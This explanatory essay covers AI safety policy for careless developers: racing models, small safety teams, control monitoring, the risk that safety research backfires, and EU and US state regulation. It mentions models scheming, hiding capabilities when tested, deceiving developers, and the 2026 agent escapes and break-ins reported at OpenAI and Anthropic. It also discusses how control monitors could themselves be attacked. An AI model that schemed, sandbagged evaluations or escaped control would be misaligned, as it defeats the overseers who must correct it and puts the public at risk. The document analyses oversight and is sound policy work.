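Both firms in that model are rational and would lose everything in a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, drop the assumption that each firm knows this about the other. In their model, stopping is permanent, and each firm learns that its rival has stopped only after a delay. Each also thinks its rival might be a "crazy type" that never stops, which is the closest any of these models comes to a neglectful developer.

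They examine a situation where each firm would prefer to stop if the other did. The result depends on trust, meaning how likely each firm thinks it is that its rival is rational:

- With low trust, both firms always race until disaster.
- With intermediate trust, they might stop immediately or race until disaster.
- With high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

At intermediate levels of trust, a modest improvement in monitoring can prevent both firms from stopping early, because it encourages each to wait until it sees the other stop. Immediate stopping becomes stable again only once monitoring is fast enough.

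Careful developers race too if they think it likely enough that a rival will never stop. A neglectful developer can therefore prevent restraint even if it isn't in the lead, and possibly even if it doesn't exist. A pause that sets a developer back and that outsiders can verify is evidence that it would stop, so it could reduce risk beyond its direct effect by making others more willing to stop.

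## Can technical research still help where developers neglect safety?

A developer that would never slow down for safety may still let some of its staff make its systems safer. Shlegeris imagines ten worried employees at such a company. It occasionally talks about the risks of AGI but doesn't take seriously the possibility that its own models are scheming, which means secretly pursuing aims that their developers never intended. Shlegeris finds it plausible that the clear leader in AI will be this irresponsible, and very likely that at least some developers will be if many companies deploy powerful AI at the same time. He worries that safety researchers too often plan for a responsible developer with a large lead.

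### Ten people in a careless company

The ten can try the same things as a responsible company, on a smaller scale. They can gather concrete evidence of danger to make their colleagues more willing to act, and install safeguards that make it harder for an AI to escape or do serious damage. They can also do alignment research to try to produce a model that people could trust as far as possible with later decisions.

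Shlegeris pictures a company where employees who want something done can often just do it. This gives the ten employees working on safety some freedom but little influence over anyone else. Their safeguards must therefore use little compute, because the team might have only 3% of the company's, and be easy to comply with, because the company will remove anything that makes other people's work harder. The ten can use a program as complicated as they like to read records of the AI's activity if they run it themselves, but a rule that every programmer has to follow must be very simple.

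Ten people can't invent all this alone, and Shlegeris expects far more people who share their concerns to work outside the company than inside it. He therefore wants outsiders to produce exportable research, meaning safety techniques that the ten can adopt. If an irresponsible company is in the lead, he suggests that responsible companies behind it should perhaps prioritize such research over reducing the risks from their own systems. If several companies are equally advanced, the ten should concentrate on preventing a catastrophe at their own company, because people elsewhere can do the research that benefits everyone.

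Outsiders can usefully export a safety technique only if it doesn't take too many resources to use. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarises a draft plan by Ryan Greenblatt and a co-author for a responsible company that is ahead by 1–12 months. One way for that company to prevent disaster is to solve alignment and give its rivals the solution. If the solution takes few resources, the rivals will use it. If it still takes many, rivals that are racing hard will choose not to, and Greenblatt and his co-author expect that those rivals will very likely end up with a rogue AI. A resource-intensive technique might still protect the company that invented it, but it wouldn't help the ten.

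### How much could the ten achieve?

Several people who replied to Shlegeris thought he was too optimistic. A commenter named Rohin, drawing on experience at Google, objected that almost anything useful disrupts someone else's work. Even finding out how a system works means bothering the people who run it, and information spreads poorly in a large, fast-moving company unless somebody makes an effort to share it. Another commenter agreed, adding that engineers in a hurry get something barely working and move on, so they need a good reason to risk breaking it. Shlegeris replied that Google's systems are unusually complicated.

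Rohin allowed one exception. The ten could monitor the company's internal use of AI by reading the records afterwards instead of holding up each action for approval. This would still inconvenience some people, but probably not many, and the ten could combine it with other analysis that the company finds useful. It would catch some kinds of sabotage too late, but learning of an attempted escape a day afterwards is still better than never finding out.

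The 3% figure also met resistance. Ten people in a research staff of about 1,000 would get 1% of the compute if the company shared it equally. A commenter who had persuaded Shlegeris to go higher argued that some of the team's requests would be easy to justify on other grounds. Rohin would go lower, to perhaps 0.3%, because the ten aren't building large models and the company values their work less than other research. In another reply, a commenter compared the 3% with OpenAI's promise to give its former "superalignment" team 20% of the compute it had by then, spread over four years, and thought 3% of a laboratory's compute was probably more. The commenter also noted that OpenAI had broken the promise.

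The disagreement over compute matters less than it seems, because Rohin thinks a team can do useful safety work with 0.3% of the compute. The choice of people may matter more. Commenters doubted that ten randomly chosen safety researchers would accomplish much, and Shlegeris agreed that some of them would need political skills unusual in the field.

The company could also make their work impossible without meaning to. It might keep its teams so separate that the ten never see the riskiest projects. It might stop hiring people who worry about misalignment because it thinks they cause trouble. If AI takes over most of the work, a small trusted group could develop the most powerful systems in secret, and the ten might not know.

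These objections rule out some safeguards, but others would still be useful. If a catastrophe at a careless company has a 50% chance of happening, and ten people with a monitor can cut that risk by even a tenth, they lower it by five percentage points. Few other ways of spending ten salaries would reduce risk by nearly as much. For this reason Shlegeris usually advises worried employees not to leave a company that has very few safety staff. In his experience, most of those who left did so because they found the work very unpleasant and thought they could do better research elsewhere, though other commenters pointed to several who publicly criticised OpenAI's attitude to risk when they left.

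One reply suggested that if even this is too ambitious, the ten could try fail-safe measures like those Gloor proposed in 2016. But these may suit the ten less well than a monitor does, because a backup goal has to be built into the model itself, and the people who train the model would have to agree to it.

### Cheaper safeguards or a bigger budget

In *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, Shlegeris describes two ways to increase safety at an AI company. Safety measures usually make an AI less useful to the company, which will give up only so much usefulness. Technical research can find measures that provide more safety for the same loss of usefulness. Persuasion or pressure can make the company accept a larger loss, which he calls increasing the safety budget.

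The remaining risk depends on both how much slowdown a company accepts and how efficient the available safety techniques are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system has a 50% risk of causing a catastrophe without safeguards, and that safeguards reduce this risk to 50% × e^(−k·b). Here b is the accepted slowdown, in percent, and k is the efficiency of the techniques, initially 0.1.

| Slowdown the company accepts | Risk with current techniques | Risk with techniques twice as efficient | Gain from research |
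|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 45.2% | 40.9% | 4.3 points |
| 5% | 30.3% | 18.4% | 11.9 points |
| 20% | 6.8% | 0.9% | 5.9 points |

Doubling the efficiency of the techniques helps the middle company most, because the careless company barely uses them and the careful one has already removed most of its risk. Persuading the careless company to accept a 5% slowdown would remove 14.9 points of risk, about three and a half times as much as doubling efficiency. Research alone would have to make the techniques five times as efficient to achieve the same reduction.

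The model works best when someone who cares about safety chooses how the company spends its budget. Redwood Research gives the example of valuable employees who could threaten to quit. The company offers them changes up to a certain total cost, and they pick the ones that reduce risk most. They can choose well because they know the company, and they can see whether it makes the changes it promised. When the company is trying to satisfy a regulator or the public instead, it can spend more without increasing the budget for useful safety measures.

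Although Shlegeris has shifted towards pressing companies for bigger sacrifices, he still thinks that a few people with cheap techniques could provide important protection. Thinking from the company's point of view taught him and Greenblatt to suggest practical measures, but he worries that it also led him to think too much about what people with weak influence can do and too little about how to bring about major changes. The same criticism applies to much of the research on neglectful developers. The table supports his shift for careless companies if they can be persuaded at all. If pressure can't move a company from 1%, a small gain from research is better than none.

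### Matching research to political will

Greenblatt reached a similar view by asking how much safety a company in a hurry could demonstrate. He suggests that a high-assurance safety case should show that the risk of existential catastrophe over the company's lifetime is below 0.25%. If, within four years of his writing, a company builds AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually all mental work, he estimates a less than 20% chance that it will succeed in making such a case.

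Greenblatt sees two main obstacles. The company would have to protect its models from theft by the most capable states, which he thinks no company is likely to achieve that quickly. It would also have to show that the models aren't scheming. He thinks there is perhaps a 15% chance that the evidence will look good enough to lower his estimate of the chance of scheming to about 3%. The company would then still have to cut the risk by a factor of about 12. Control techniques might achieve most of that reduction, but he thinks there is perhaps a 40% chance that even a tenfold reduction is infeasible without making the company uncompetitive.

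Greenblatt also doesn't expect companies to wait until they can make the case, since the wait would probably last many years. He even argues that a company notably more responsible than its rivals often shouldn't wait, because it can use its AI to reduce the danger from everyone else. This is the most disputable part of the argument, because Greenblatt himself expects the leaders of less responsible companies to reason the same way, and they can't all be right.

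A test can add a lot to a safety case if the model passes, yet be nearly useless in practice if nobody would change their plans when the model fails. Greenblatt therefore advises researchers to favor tests that could produce clear evidence of danger or show which safeguards work best, because both can help a company that is going ahead anyway.

Greenblatt applies the same reasoning to the whole field in his Plans A to E, which rank strategies by political will. Plans C and D involve a handover, when people let AIs manage the development of further AIs.

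| Plan | Who is willing to act | Extra time for safety work | Main task for research |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Several governments, in strong cooperation | About 10 years | Extensive safety work during slow, controlled development |
| B | The US government | 1–3 years | Focused safety work while the lead lasts |
| C | The leading company | 2–9 months | A rapid handover, even if the methods are rough |
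| D | A small team inside a company | Very little | Useful research from AIs on limited compute, and a plausibly safe handover |
| E | Almost nobody | Almost none | Greater political will |

Greenblatt recommended that most effort go to Plans C and D, where company leaders and staff have the most influence. His estimates of takeover risk show why he didn't dismiss Plan D. He put the risk at 75% under Plan E, where almost nobody works on safety, and about 45% under Plan D, where small, determined teams do. The teams don't account for all of that 30-point difference, since a company that tolerates them is probably less reckless in other ways. The original difference between Plan D and Plan A was larger, at 38 points, although he has since raised his estimate for Plan A from 7% to about 19%.

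Other researchers have put more weight on Plan A. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends this plan and describes it in detail, with decisive action by the United States and China delaying superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Greenblatt contributed to the project, and Mowshowitz quotes him in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* as saying that Plan A isn't likely to happen but that pushing for something like it seems worthwhile. Preparing for Plan D is consistent with hoping for Plan A, but the two call for different research. For example, a monitor that the ten can install is of little use to an inspector who has to check a data centre in another country.

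### Could safety research make the race more dangerous?

All of this assumes that safety research does no harm when careless companies ignore it. *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy*, a post from 2026 on the Effective Altruism Forum, challenges that assumption. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe such as human extinction.) It rests on four premises:

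1. Companies with more capable AI improve it faster than companies with less capable AI.
2. Cautious companies develop AI more slowly than reckless ones.
3. Reckless companies are more likely to cause a catastrophe.
4. Without much stronger advocacy and policy work, cautious companies will adopt more of the safeguards that researchers propose than reckless companies will.

Together, they imply that each new safeguard slows only the cautious companies. The reckless ones pull ahead, attract more investment and use their better AI to improve even faster. With less safety research, the cautious companies would have fewer checks to carry out, and luck or a breakthrough might still put one of them in front. The post concludes that the leading company is likely to be more reckless when safety research is strong and regulation is weak than in any other scenario it considers.

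The fourth premise is close to the adoption paradox, and the record of voluntary adoption mostly supports it. It matters only for burdensome safeguards, though. Careless companies may adopt a safeguard that adds almost no burden, and it hardly slows a careful company even if they don't. The third premise is reasonable for companies of equal ability. But a reckless company far behind the frontier may be less dangerous than a careful one at the frontier. The worst documented incidents of summer 2026 involved agents from OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies with the best safety grades.

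There is good reason to doubt that leads grow as fast as the first premise suggests. Redwood Research points out that advances spread between AI companies through products, new employees, conversations and hacking. A company that falls behind can therefore partly catch up without making every discovery itself. This could change if a leader used its AI mainly in secret, since rivals would have less to copy.

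The post describes the second premise as perhaps its weakest. It argues that safety work uses compute, that failed checks lead to expensive retraining, and that cautious companies turn down profitable contracts. For example, the US government designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which stopped federal contractors from using its products. But the post concedes that careless companies might lose time to their own failures, and that businesses might prefer a supplier that keeps their data safe. So far, caution doesn't seem to have made companies fall behind. In 2026, the four companies that the Future of Life Institute's reviewers described as racing hardest also had the four highest safety grades. That may be because rich companies can afford more safety work, and the post's author doesn't expect the top companies to stay level.

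Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow from them alone. The new safeguard also makes the cautious company safer, and this benefit could outweigh the harm from its lost lead. Let q be the cautious company's chance of finishing first, r the risk from its AI and R the risk from the reckless company's AI. If only the winner's AI matters, the overall risk is:

q·r + (1 − q)·R

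Suppose a safeguard reduces r by d but lowers the company's chance of finishing first by x. The overall risk rises only if:

x > q·d / (R − r + d)

If two companies are equally likely to finish first, and the risk is 20% if the cautious one wins and 50% if the reckless one does, the overall risk is 35%. A safeguard that halves the cautious company's risk to 10% does more harm than good only if it lowers that company's chance of winning by more than 12.5 percentage points. Gan's model can be used to estimate roughly how long a delay that would take. If a month's delay reduced the odds of finishing first by as much as he assumes it reduces the odds of winning the commercial prize, the safeguard would have to delay the company by almost seven months. A safeguard that removed only two percentage points of risk would do more harm than good if it delayed the company by more than about seven weeks.

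The argument is a good reason to avoid slow safeguards that achieve little. It is a weaker case against safety research in general, partly because research adds options that a careful company can turn down. Shlegeris's rushed but reasonable developer compares the risk from its own AI with the risk from letting a rival get ahead, and would reject a safeguard that brought a small benefit but lost it the race. Research would lead such a company to a worse decision only if the company misjudged the trade-off, or if critics pressed it to adopt every new safeguard regardless.

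Even the faster racing in Gan's model, which cancels 26–34% of the benefit of better safety techniques, leaves research lowering the risk overall.

### Just safe enough to release

Research might also do harm by making a dangerous system safe enough to release. This worry applies only if the developer cares about the harm a catastrophe would do to it, but not the harm to others.

Suppose that such a developer would gain 1 unit from releasing a system and lose 10 from causing a catastrophe. It will release the system once the risk falls below 10%. If the world would lose 1,000 units in the catastrophe, the release isn't worthwhile for everyone until the risk is below 0.1%. At a risk of 15%, the developer holds the system back. If new research then lowers the risk to 9%, the developer releases the system, and the research has raised the actual risk from zero to 9%.

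This result depends on nobody else releasing the 15% version. If there is more than a 60% chance that someone would have done so anyway, research reduces the expected risk. Research also does no harm when a developer is so neglectful that it would have released the system at 15% itself, since any safeguard it accepts lowers the risk. The worry is therefore greatest with moderately cautious developers, who would hold back the 15% version but would not wait until a release was good for everyone.

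In the talk *Sociotechnical AI safety*, the AI researcher David Krueger calls a similar problem the "ditch of danger". Nobody has much reason to deploy an AI that ignores instructions. As alignment improves, the AI becomes useful, and the incentive to deploy it becomes huge before anyone can fully trust it. He imagines a system that would earn its owner a billion dollars but has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everybody. With about eight billion people alive, that is 8,000 expected deaths, nearly all among people who would have no share in the profit.

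How much harm partial progress in safety research can do depends on how small and large failures are related. If the research that stops small failures also prevents large ones, each advance makes the system safer. But if it fixes only the everyday faults that would have kept a product off the market, more people end up using a system that can still, in rare cases, fail catastrophically. Techniques that make an AI more obedient in ordinary tasks are more likely to have this effect than techniques that limit the damage it can do.

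*Legible vs illegible AI safety problems*, by Wei Dai, offers a way to tell which research is likely to bring a release forward. A problem is legible if company leaders and governments can understand it, and they are unlikely to allow deployment until such a problem appears solved. Solving it lets them deploy sooner, so Dai thinks this work has low or even negative value for reducing existential risk. Leaders may deploy an AI despite an illegible problem because they don't see it, so solving that problem doesn't hasten the release.

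Precautions against the worst outcomes are mostly illegible in this sense. No company is known to have held back a model because the model lacked a backup goal, so work on backup goals is unlikely to make anyone release a model sooner. But a developer that can't see the problem has no reason to adopt the solution. The research least likely to backfire in Dai's way is therefore also among the least likely to be adopted voluntarily. Explaining the problem could help with both difficulties, since leaders who understand the problem have a reason to wait for a solution and to use it once it exists.

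### Research that does not need the developer's consent

The Effective Altruism Forum post proposes more spending on lobbying, advocacy and policy, preferably without cutting research. Research and policy are less separate than this proposal implies. A government can't require a test that nobody has designed, and when developers neglect safety, some of the most useful technical work produces things that people other than those developers can use.

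The simplest case is research that produces evidence of danger. Such evidence works best on a developer that shares the researchers' values but underestimates the risk, and Shlegeris notes that this kind of developer will even be grateful for it. An indifferent company may try to stop its employees from publishing the research, or from doing it at all. Outsiders can do it instead, although someone replying to Shlegeris pointed out that the company might doubt their results. The evidence can still reach legislators, investors and the company's own staff. Greenblatt thinks companies would probably not pause over a 5% annual risk of existential catastrophe. At least some might if their leaders believed the risk was above 50%, but he thinks it could take very clear evidence to convince them of that.

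Tests that a regulator can require have to give meaningful results even when the company would rather they didn't, which favours some techniques over others. Shlegeris prefers control to alignment partly because outsiders can evaluate it more reliably. Assessing alignment requires them to judge what an AI is really trying to do, whereas to assess control they can assume the worst about its aims, play its part and see whether the safeguards stop them. A reader of the Redwood Research post warned that many monitors are themselves open to attack, so AI's growing ability to hack could cancel much of the benefit. A test that a system passed last year may therefore be of little use in judging this year's model.

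Rules based on a risk estimate are harder to make work. Shlegeris expects AI companies to impose a takeover risk of 10% or 20% a year, levels he thinks regulators would consider insane if they believed them. If a law limited the risk and a company reported that it was below the limit, he would doubt the company's estimate before he doubted the limit. Researchers can help by designing tests whose results don't depend on the company's judgement, though a company may still comply only for show.

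Verification tools let one party check what another is doing with its AI. The alignment roadmap suggests using AI labour to improve them, for instance by designing better safeguards for chips, searching for secret projects, and building monitors that inspect a rival's work but report only whether the rival is keeping to an agreement. The monitors are meant to reassure companies and states that want to keep their secrets. Much of this work is relatively easy to check, because one team can build a tool and another can try to defeat it. The purpose is to gain time, since a government may be more willing to agree to a slowdown if it can tell whether others are cheating. According to Greenblatt, verification and very strong transparency are the core of Plan A, and would help a lot even in a partial or badly executed version.

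A careful company can develop these tools for use on a careless one, unlike the safeguards that the ten install. The tools also avoid the main fault that the Effective Altruism Forum post finds in safety research, because checkable rules slow reckless companies too. However, they achieve nothing until a government or another body with power decides to use them.

Defences run by third parties don't need the developer's consent or a new agreement. Companies that make synthetic DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences whatever AI their customers used, and people who maintain widely used software can fix flaws before an AI finds them. In the *AI 2040* scenario, a small share of the wealth from rapid growth goes to protective technologies of this sort. Because their value hardly depends on how careful AI developers are, poor adoption by developers reduces it much less than it does for other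 worst-case measures. These defences are better suited to some dangers than others. Screening DNA orders makes one kind of attack harder, but it does little about an AI that gains control of the company that built it, and nothing obvious about the conflicts between AIs that worry Baumann.

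## Can regulation bind a developer that would not act on its own?

A government can make a safety measure compulsory. A developer that cares nothing about catastrophe might then adopt the measure to avoid a penalty, so adoption depends on detection and punishment instead of goodwill. A company interested only in money will obey when:

chance of detection × penalty > gain from neglect

The chance of detection here is the chance that a regulator both discovers the violation and penalises it. The gain from neglect is what the company saves in money and staff time, plus the value of any lead over its rivals.

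In the earlier example with three possible worlds, a measure had a 10% chance of adoption in the neglectful world. If a legal duty raised that chance to 60%, the measure would remove another 2.5 percentage points of risk, more than it removed in all three worlds together without the duty. But the paradox could return in enforcement. Regulators may be least likely to detect violations by a neglectful developer, the most dangerous kind, because it runs few tests and keeps few records.

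### Can a fine outweigh a lead?

Article 101 of the European Union's AI Act allows the European Commission to fine providers of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum fine is $1.5 billion. If a violation had a 50% chance of being detected, the expected fine would be at most $0.75 billion.

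That is probably enough to make the developer pay for documentation, routine tests and some extra specialists, but it is small compared with what a lead could be worth. Suppose three equal developers compete for a commercial prize of $500 billion, an invented figure, and a head start improves a developer's odds as much as Gan assumes in his model of the race.

| Head start over both rivals | Chance of winning the prize | Value of the head start | Fine needed at 50% detection |
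|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | – | – |
| 1 month | 35.0% | $8 billion | $17 billion |
| 3 months | 38.5% | $26 billion | $52 billion |
| 6 months | 44.0% | $53 billion | $106 billion |

A fine would have to exceed a developer's entire annual turnover to deter it from skipping three months of safety work. The EU's maximum fine would be enough only if the prize were worth less than about $15 billion. The Commission also calculates the limit from the previous year's turnover, so a company that triples its sales in a year risks a fine of only about 1% of its current turnover.

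The Commission has a stronger power. In extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", its spokesman Thomas Regnier said in September (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

Stopping a model's deployment may deter a developer more than a fine would, because it takes away the lead gained by releasing early. Suppose a developer skips tests and releases a model three months early. If there is a 50% chance that the regulator will notice and stop sales for more than six months, the developer loses more time on average than it saves. The regulator can set this penalty without estimating what the lead is worth, and the developer loses more money when the product is more profitable.

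But the Commission can halt sales only in the EU. The developer would keep its lead elsewhere and could go on using the model for its own research. A halt would also hurt European businesses that rely on the model, so developers may doubt that the Commission would order one.

### What must developers do before harm occurs?

Four of the six laws below bind developers directly. The other two, both Californian, create rules for the people who audit them.

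| Law | Whom it binds | Main duties before harm occurs | Does it reach models used only inside the company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for the riskiest | Documentation, tests, risk reduction, security | Disputed |
| California SB 53 | Developers of very large models, mainly those with revenue above $500 million | Published safety framework, report before each release | Yes, through confidential summaries |
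| California SB 813 | Auditors that want official recognition | None for developers | No duty |
| California AB 1405 | AI auditors | None for developers | No duty |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Published framework, reports, annual audit | Yes, through summaries sent to the state |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Published framework, reports | Probably |

The EU's rules have two tiers. According to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), every provider of a general-purpose model must prepare technical documents, describe the model's abilities and limits to companies that build on it, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training material. If a model has "systemic risk", meaning it could cause large-scale harm, the provider must also test it for weaknesses and misuse, reduce the risks, report serious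 incidents and protect the model from cyberattack. Releasing such a model under an open licence does not exempt its developer.

These duties began on 2 August 2025, with extra time for models already on the market, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The EU has delayed separate duties for high-risk AI systems. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can now evaluate models before release. It can fine a developer just for refusing access for an evaluation.

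California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), applies to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties fall only on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These larger companies must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Before releasing a new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident, such as a model escaping its developer's control, could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

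The developer decides which abilities would make a model too dangerous and what to do about them, so a neglectful developer can write a weak framework and follow it. If it breaks the law, the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which a company with $50 billion in annual revenue earns in about ten minutes. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, amendments cut this maximum from $10 million.

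The revenue threshold leaves another gap, because a small, careless company with a very large model escapes most of the duties. Lawmakers acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller developers might pose significant catastrophic risks in the future.

In September 2026 California's governor signed two laws about auditors. The first, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to set criteria by 2028 for "independent verification organizations" with expertise in assessing AI risks. No developer has to hire one. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, which promoted the bill, called it a "voluntary flexible framework". Under an earlier draft, described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), certification would have given developers immunity from civil claims for harm their AI caused. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in such a case but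 does not settle it. The change removed a strong incentive to volunteer, but it also removed the danger that a lenient certificate would protect a careless company.

The second law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors who carry out covered audits to register with the state from 2029. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) lists the independence rules these auditors must follow. Neither law creates demand for audits among developers that don't already want them.

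Illinois does create that demand. SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, requires large developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). MS Law Group's *Illinois takes aim at frontier AI* puts the revenue threshold at $500 million. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). California allows 15 days in ordinary cases. The Illinois law takes effect in January 2027, but its framework and audit requirements start a year later.

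New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is closer to California's law and does not require an annual audit. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* lists the duties that the three states share, including a safety framework, transparency reports and incident reports. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws together amount to a national standard, because developers will offer their models in all three states. That would give the United States something close to a common rule, as long as federal law does not override the state laws. But the shared duties are mostly about disclosure, and none of the three laws sets a level of risk at which a developer must stop.

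### Models that never leave the company

A law that applies only when a company sells a model can miss some of the worst dangers. Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development* gives several reasons:

- A company may discover that a model is dangerous only after building it, and by then somebody could steal it or release it by accident.
- A sufficiently capable model might recognise a test and hide what it can do.
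- AI agents that keep learning have no clear point at which training ends and deployment begins.

The centre wants governments to decide which systems are too risky to build, and to require evidence of safety before development starts. In principle, this would bind developers that would not act on their own, but the regulator would have to know that a company was about to start. A company that hides a project from its own safety staff is unlikely to tell the government about it.

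The American laws are more modest. Under SB 53, a large developer's framework has to cover risks from internal use, including the risk that a model evades its supervisors. The developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of those risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. Illinois also requires regular summaries. The state can learn about a danger this way, but the public can't read California's summaries, and SB 53 gives the office no power to stop the work.

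California's definition of a reportable incident is also narrow. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. Deception by a model counts only if it undermines the developer's controls, greatly increases catastrophic risk and happens outside an evaluation designed to provoke it. The July break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody and began in a cybersecurity evaluation, so a developer could plausibly argue that it need not report a similar incident.

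The summer's incidents have raised the question of whether the EU's AI Act covers internal testing. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers think the Act's research exemption excludes it. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's head of technology policy, maintains that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. Sources quoted in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* suggested getting around the exemption by treating the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If the Commission loses this argument, a developer could keep its most dangerous model off the market and use it internally with little interference from the Act.

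### The Commission's first cases

The Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* divides them into two groups. Some went to developers of highly advanced models and covered security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of released models. The others went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor joined informal talks with the office.

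OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered documents about their agents' break-ins. The AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Euronews, as relayed by Constantin. The Commission wants to know how many incidents there were, whether any affected European companies, and how the two developers have since changed their risk assessments. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports that it received their replies on 24 November. In early December, Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings that month or in January, but a spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information. The Commission had not penalised either company.

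Proceedings that open in January 2027 would begin about six months after the Hugging Face attack. That is quick for a new regulator but slow for an AI race, since a developer could have used a three-month lead long before then. Both companies had also disclosed their incidents publicly. A developer that hides its failures would be much harder to investigate, so these cases are poor evidence of how likely a regulator is to detect hidden failures, which are the ones where detection matters most.

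California's enforcement should become easier to judge from January 2027, when the Office of Emergency Services must start publishing annual, anonymised reports on the incidents it has reviewed.

### What happens to a company that refuses to sign?

The EU's code of practice shows how a voluntary scheme can work with a compulsory law behind it. Independent experts wrote the code to help companies demonstrate that they comply with the AI Act, and the EU published it in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency and copyright, and one on safety and security that is only for providers of the most advanced models.

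Arab48 names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories. In July 2025, Meta announced that it would not sign, and xAI said that it would sign only the safety and security chapter.

Refusing to sign the code doesn't exempt a company from the Act. Mätzler explains in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that a provider can either sign or meet the same requirements another way. The maximum fine is the same either way, although the Commission has to take commitments under the code into account when it sets the amount. The main disadvantage of refusing is therefore uncertainty, because the company has to persuade the Commission that its own methods are good enough.

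Signing the code seems to be weak evidence that a company is careful. Mistral signed it but came last in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index, while Meta refused and scored four times as high. If the code were the only safeguard, regulators would have little idea which companies to worry about.

The first requests for information are more encouraging. In a purely voluntary scheme, companies that don't join escape attention, but here the AI Office wrote to more than 30 companies partly because they had not joined. But the requests were about training data and copyright. Anyone can check whether a company has published a summary of its training data, while judging whether its precautions against catastrophe would work takes access and expertise.

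### Compliance for show

A company can obey all these laws without becoming much safer because, as Shlegeris warned, it is then trying to satisfy the regulator. Company lobbyists may weaken the rules before they pass. Afterwards, effort can go into what Redwood Research calls "safety theater", or into problems unrelated to catastrophe. The laws in California and Illinois are vulnerable to this because they mainly produce documents.

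Even so, compliance for show can be better than nothing. In the example with three worlds, a properly used measure halves the risk. Suppose a law makes every neglectful developer adopt it, but they use it so carelessly that it cuts the risk by only a tenth. Weighted by the probability of the neglectful world, this removes 1 point of risk there, compared with 0.5 points under voluntary adoption. But careful developers may also start to do only what an inspector will check. If every developer used the measure this carelessly, its total effect would fall from 2.1 points to about 1.6, even with universal adoption. A mandate should therefore set a minimum without giving careful companies a reason to abandon better methods.

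Shlegeris still sees uses for outside pressure. He suggests steering a company's wish to look safe towards measures that help, and campaigning for specific actions that are politically achievable and easy to verify.

Audits make it harder for a company to fake its safety measures, but much depends on what the auditor examines. An auditor who checks whether a company follows its own framework can expose a monitor whose output nobody reads, but may have to approve a framework that never required a monitor. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), Illinois has rules on auditors' access and on the publication of results, which should at least let outsiders compare what different companies asked their auditors to check.

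The auditor also has to be willing to give bad news. Under SB 813, a recognised verifier can accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses, but the payment can't depend on the result. AB 1405 bars auditors from seeking or accepting a job with a company while auditing it. An earlier draft would have banned such jobs for 12 months after the audit, much like the waiting periods that Brundage and colleagues recommend. Without that waiting period, an auditor who hopes to join the company after the audit still has a reason to be lenient.

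Protecting whistleblowers can directly raise the chance of detection, because employees know things that no document reveals. SB 53 bans retaliation against covered employees who tell the authorities about a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk or a violation of the law. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to their punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished them anyway for legitimate reasons. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports.

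SB 53's whistleblower protection is weakest at the companies where it is most needed. It covers only employees whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, and amendments removed contractors. A company with no safety team would have few such employees. Other staff can still use California's general protection when they report a violation, but a programmer who sees a serious danger that breaks no rule has less protection. The ten worried employees Shlegeris imagined would be better protected, since a company that tolerates a safety team has employees the law covers.

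Liability for false statements directly addresses pretence. Under SB 53, developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, and large developers may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. The EU can impose its much larger fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to a formal request. These rules matter because a company can lose money by being honest. In an interview reported in cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, Virkkunen said that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market. That advice is reasonable, but it gives companies a motive to play down what they know.

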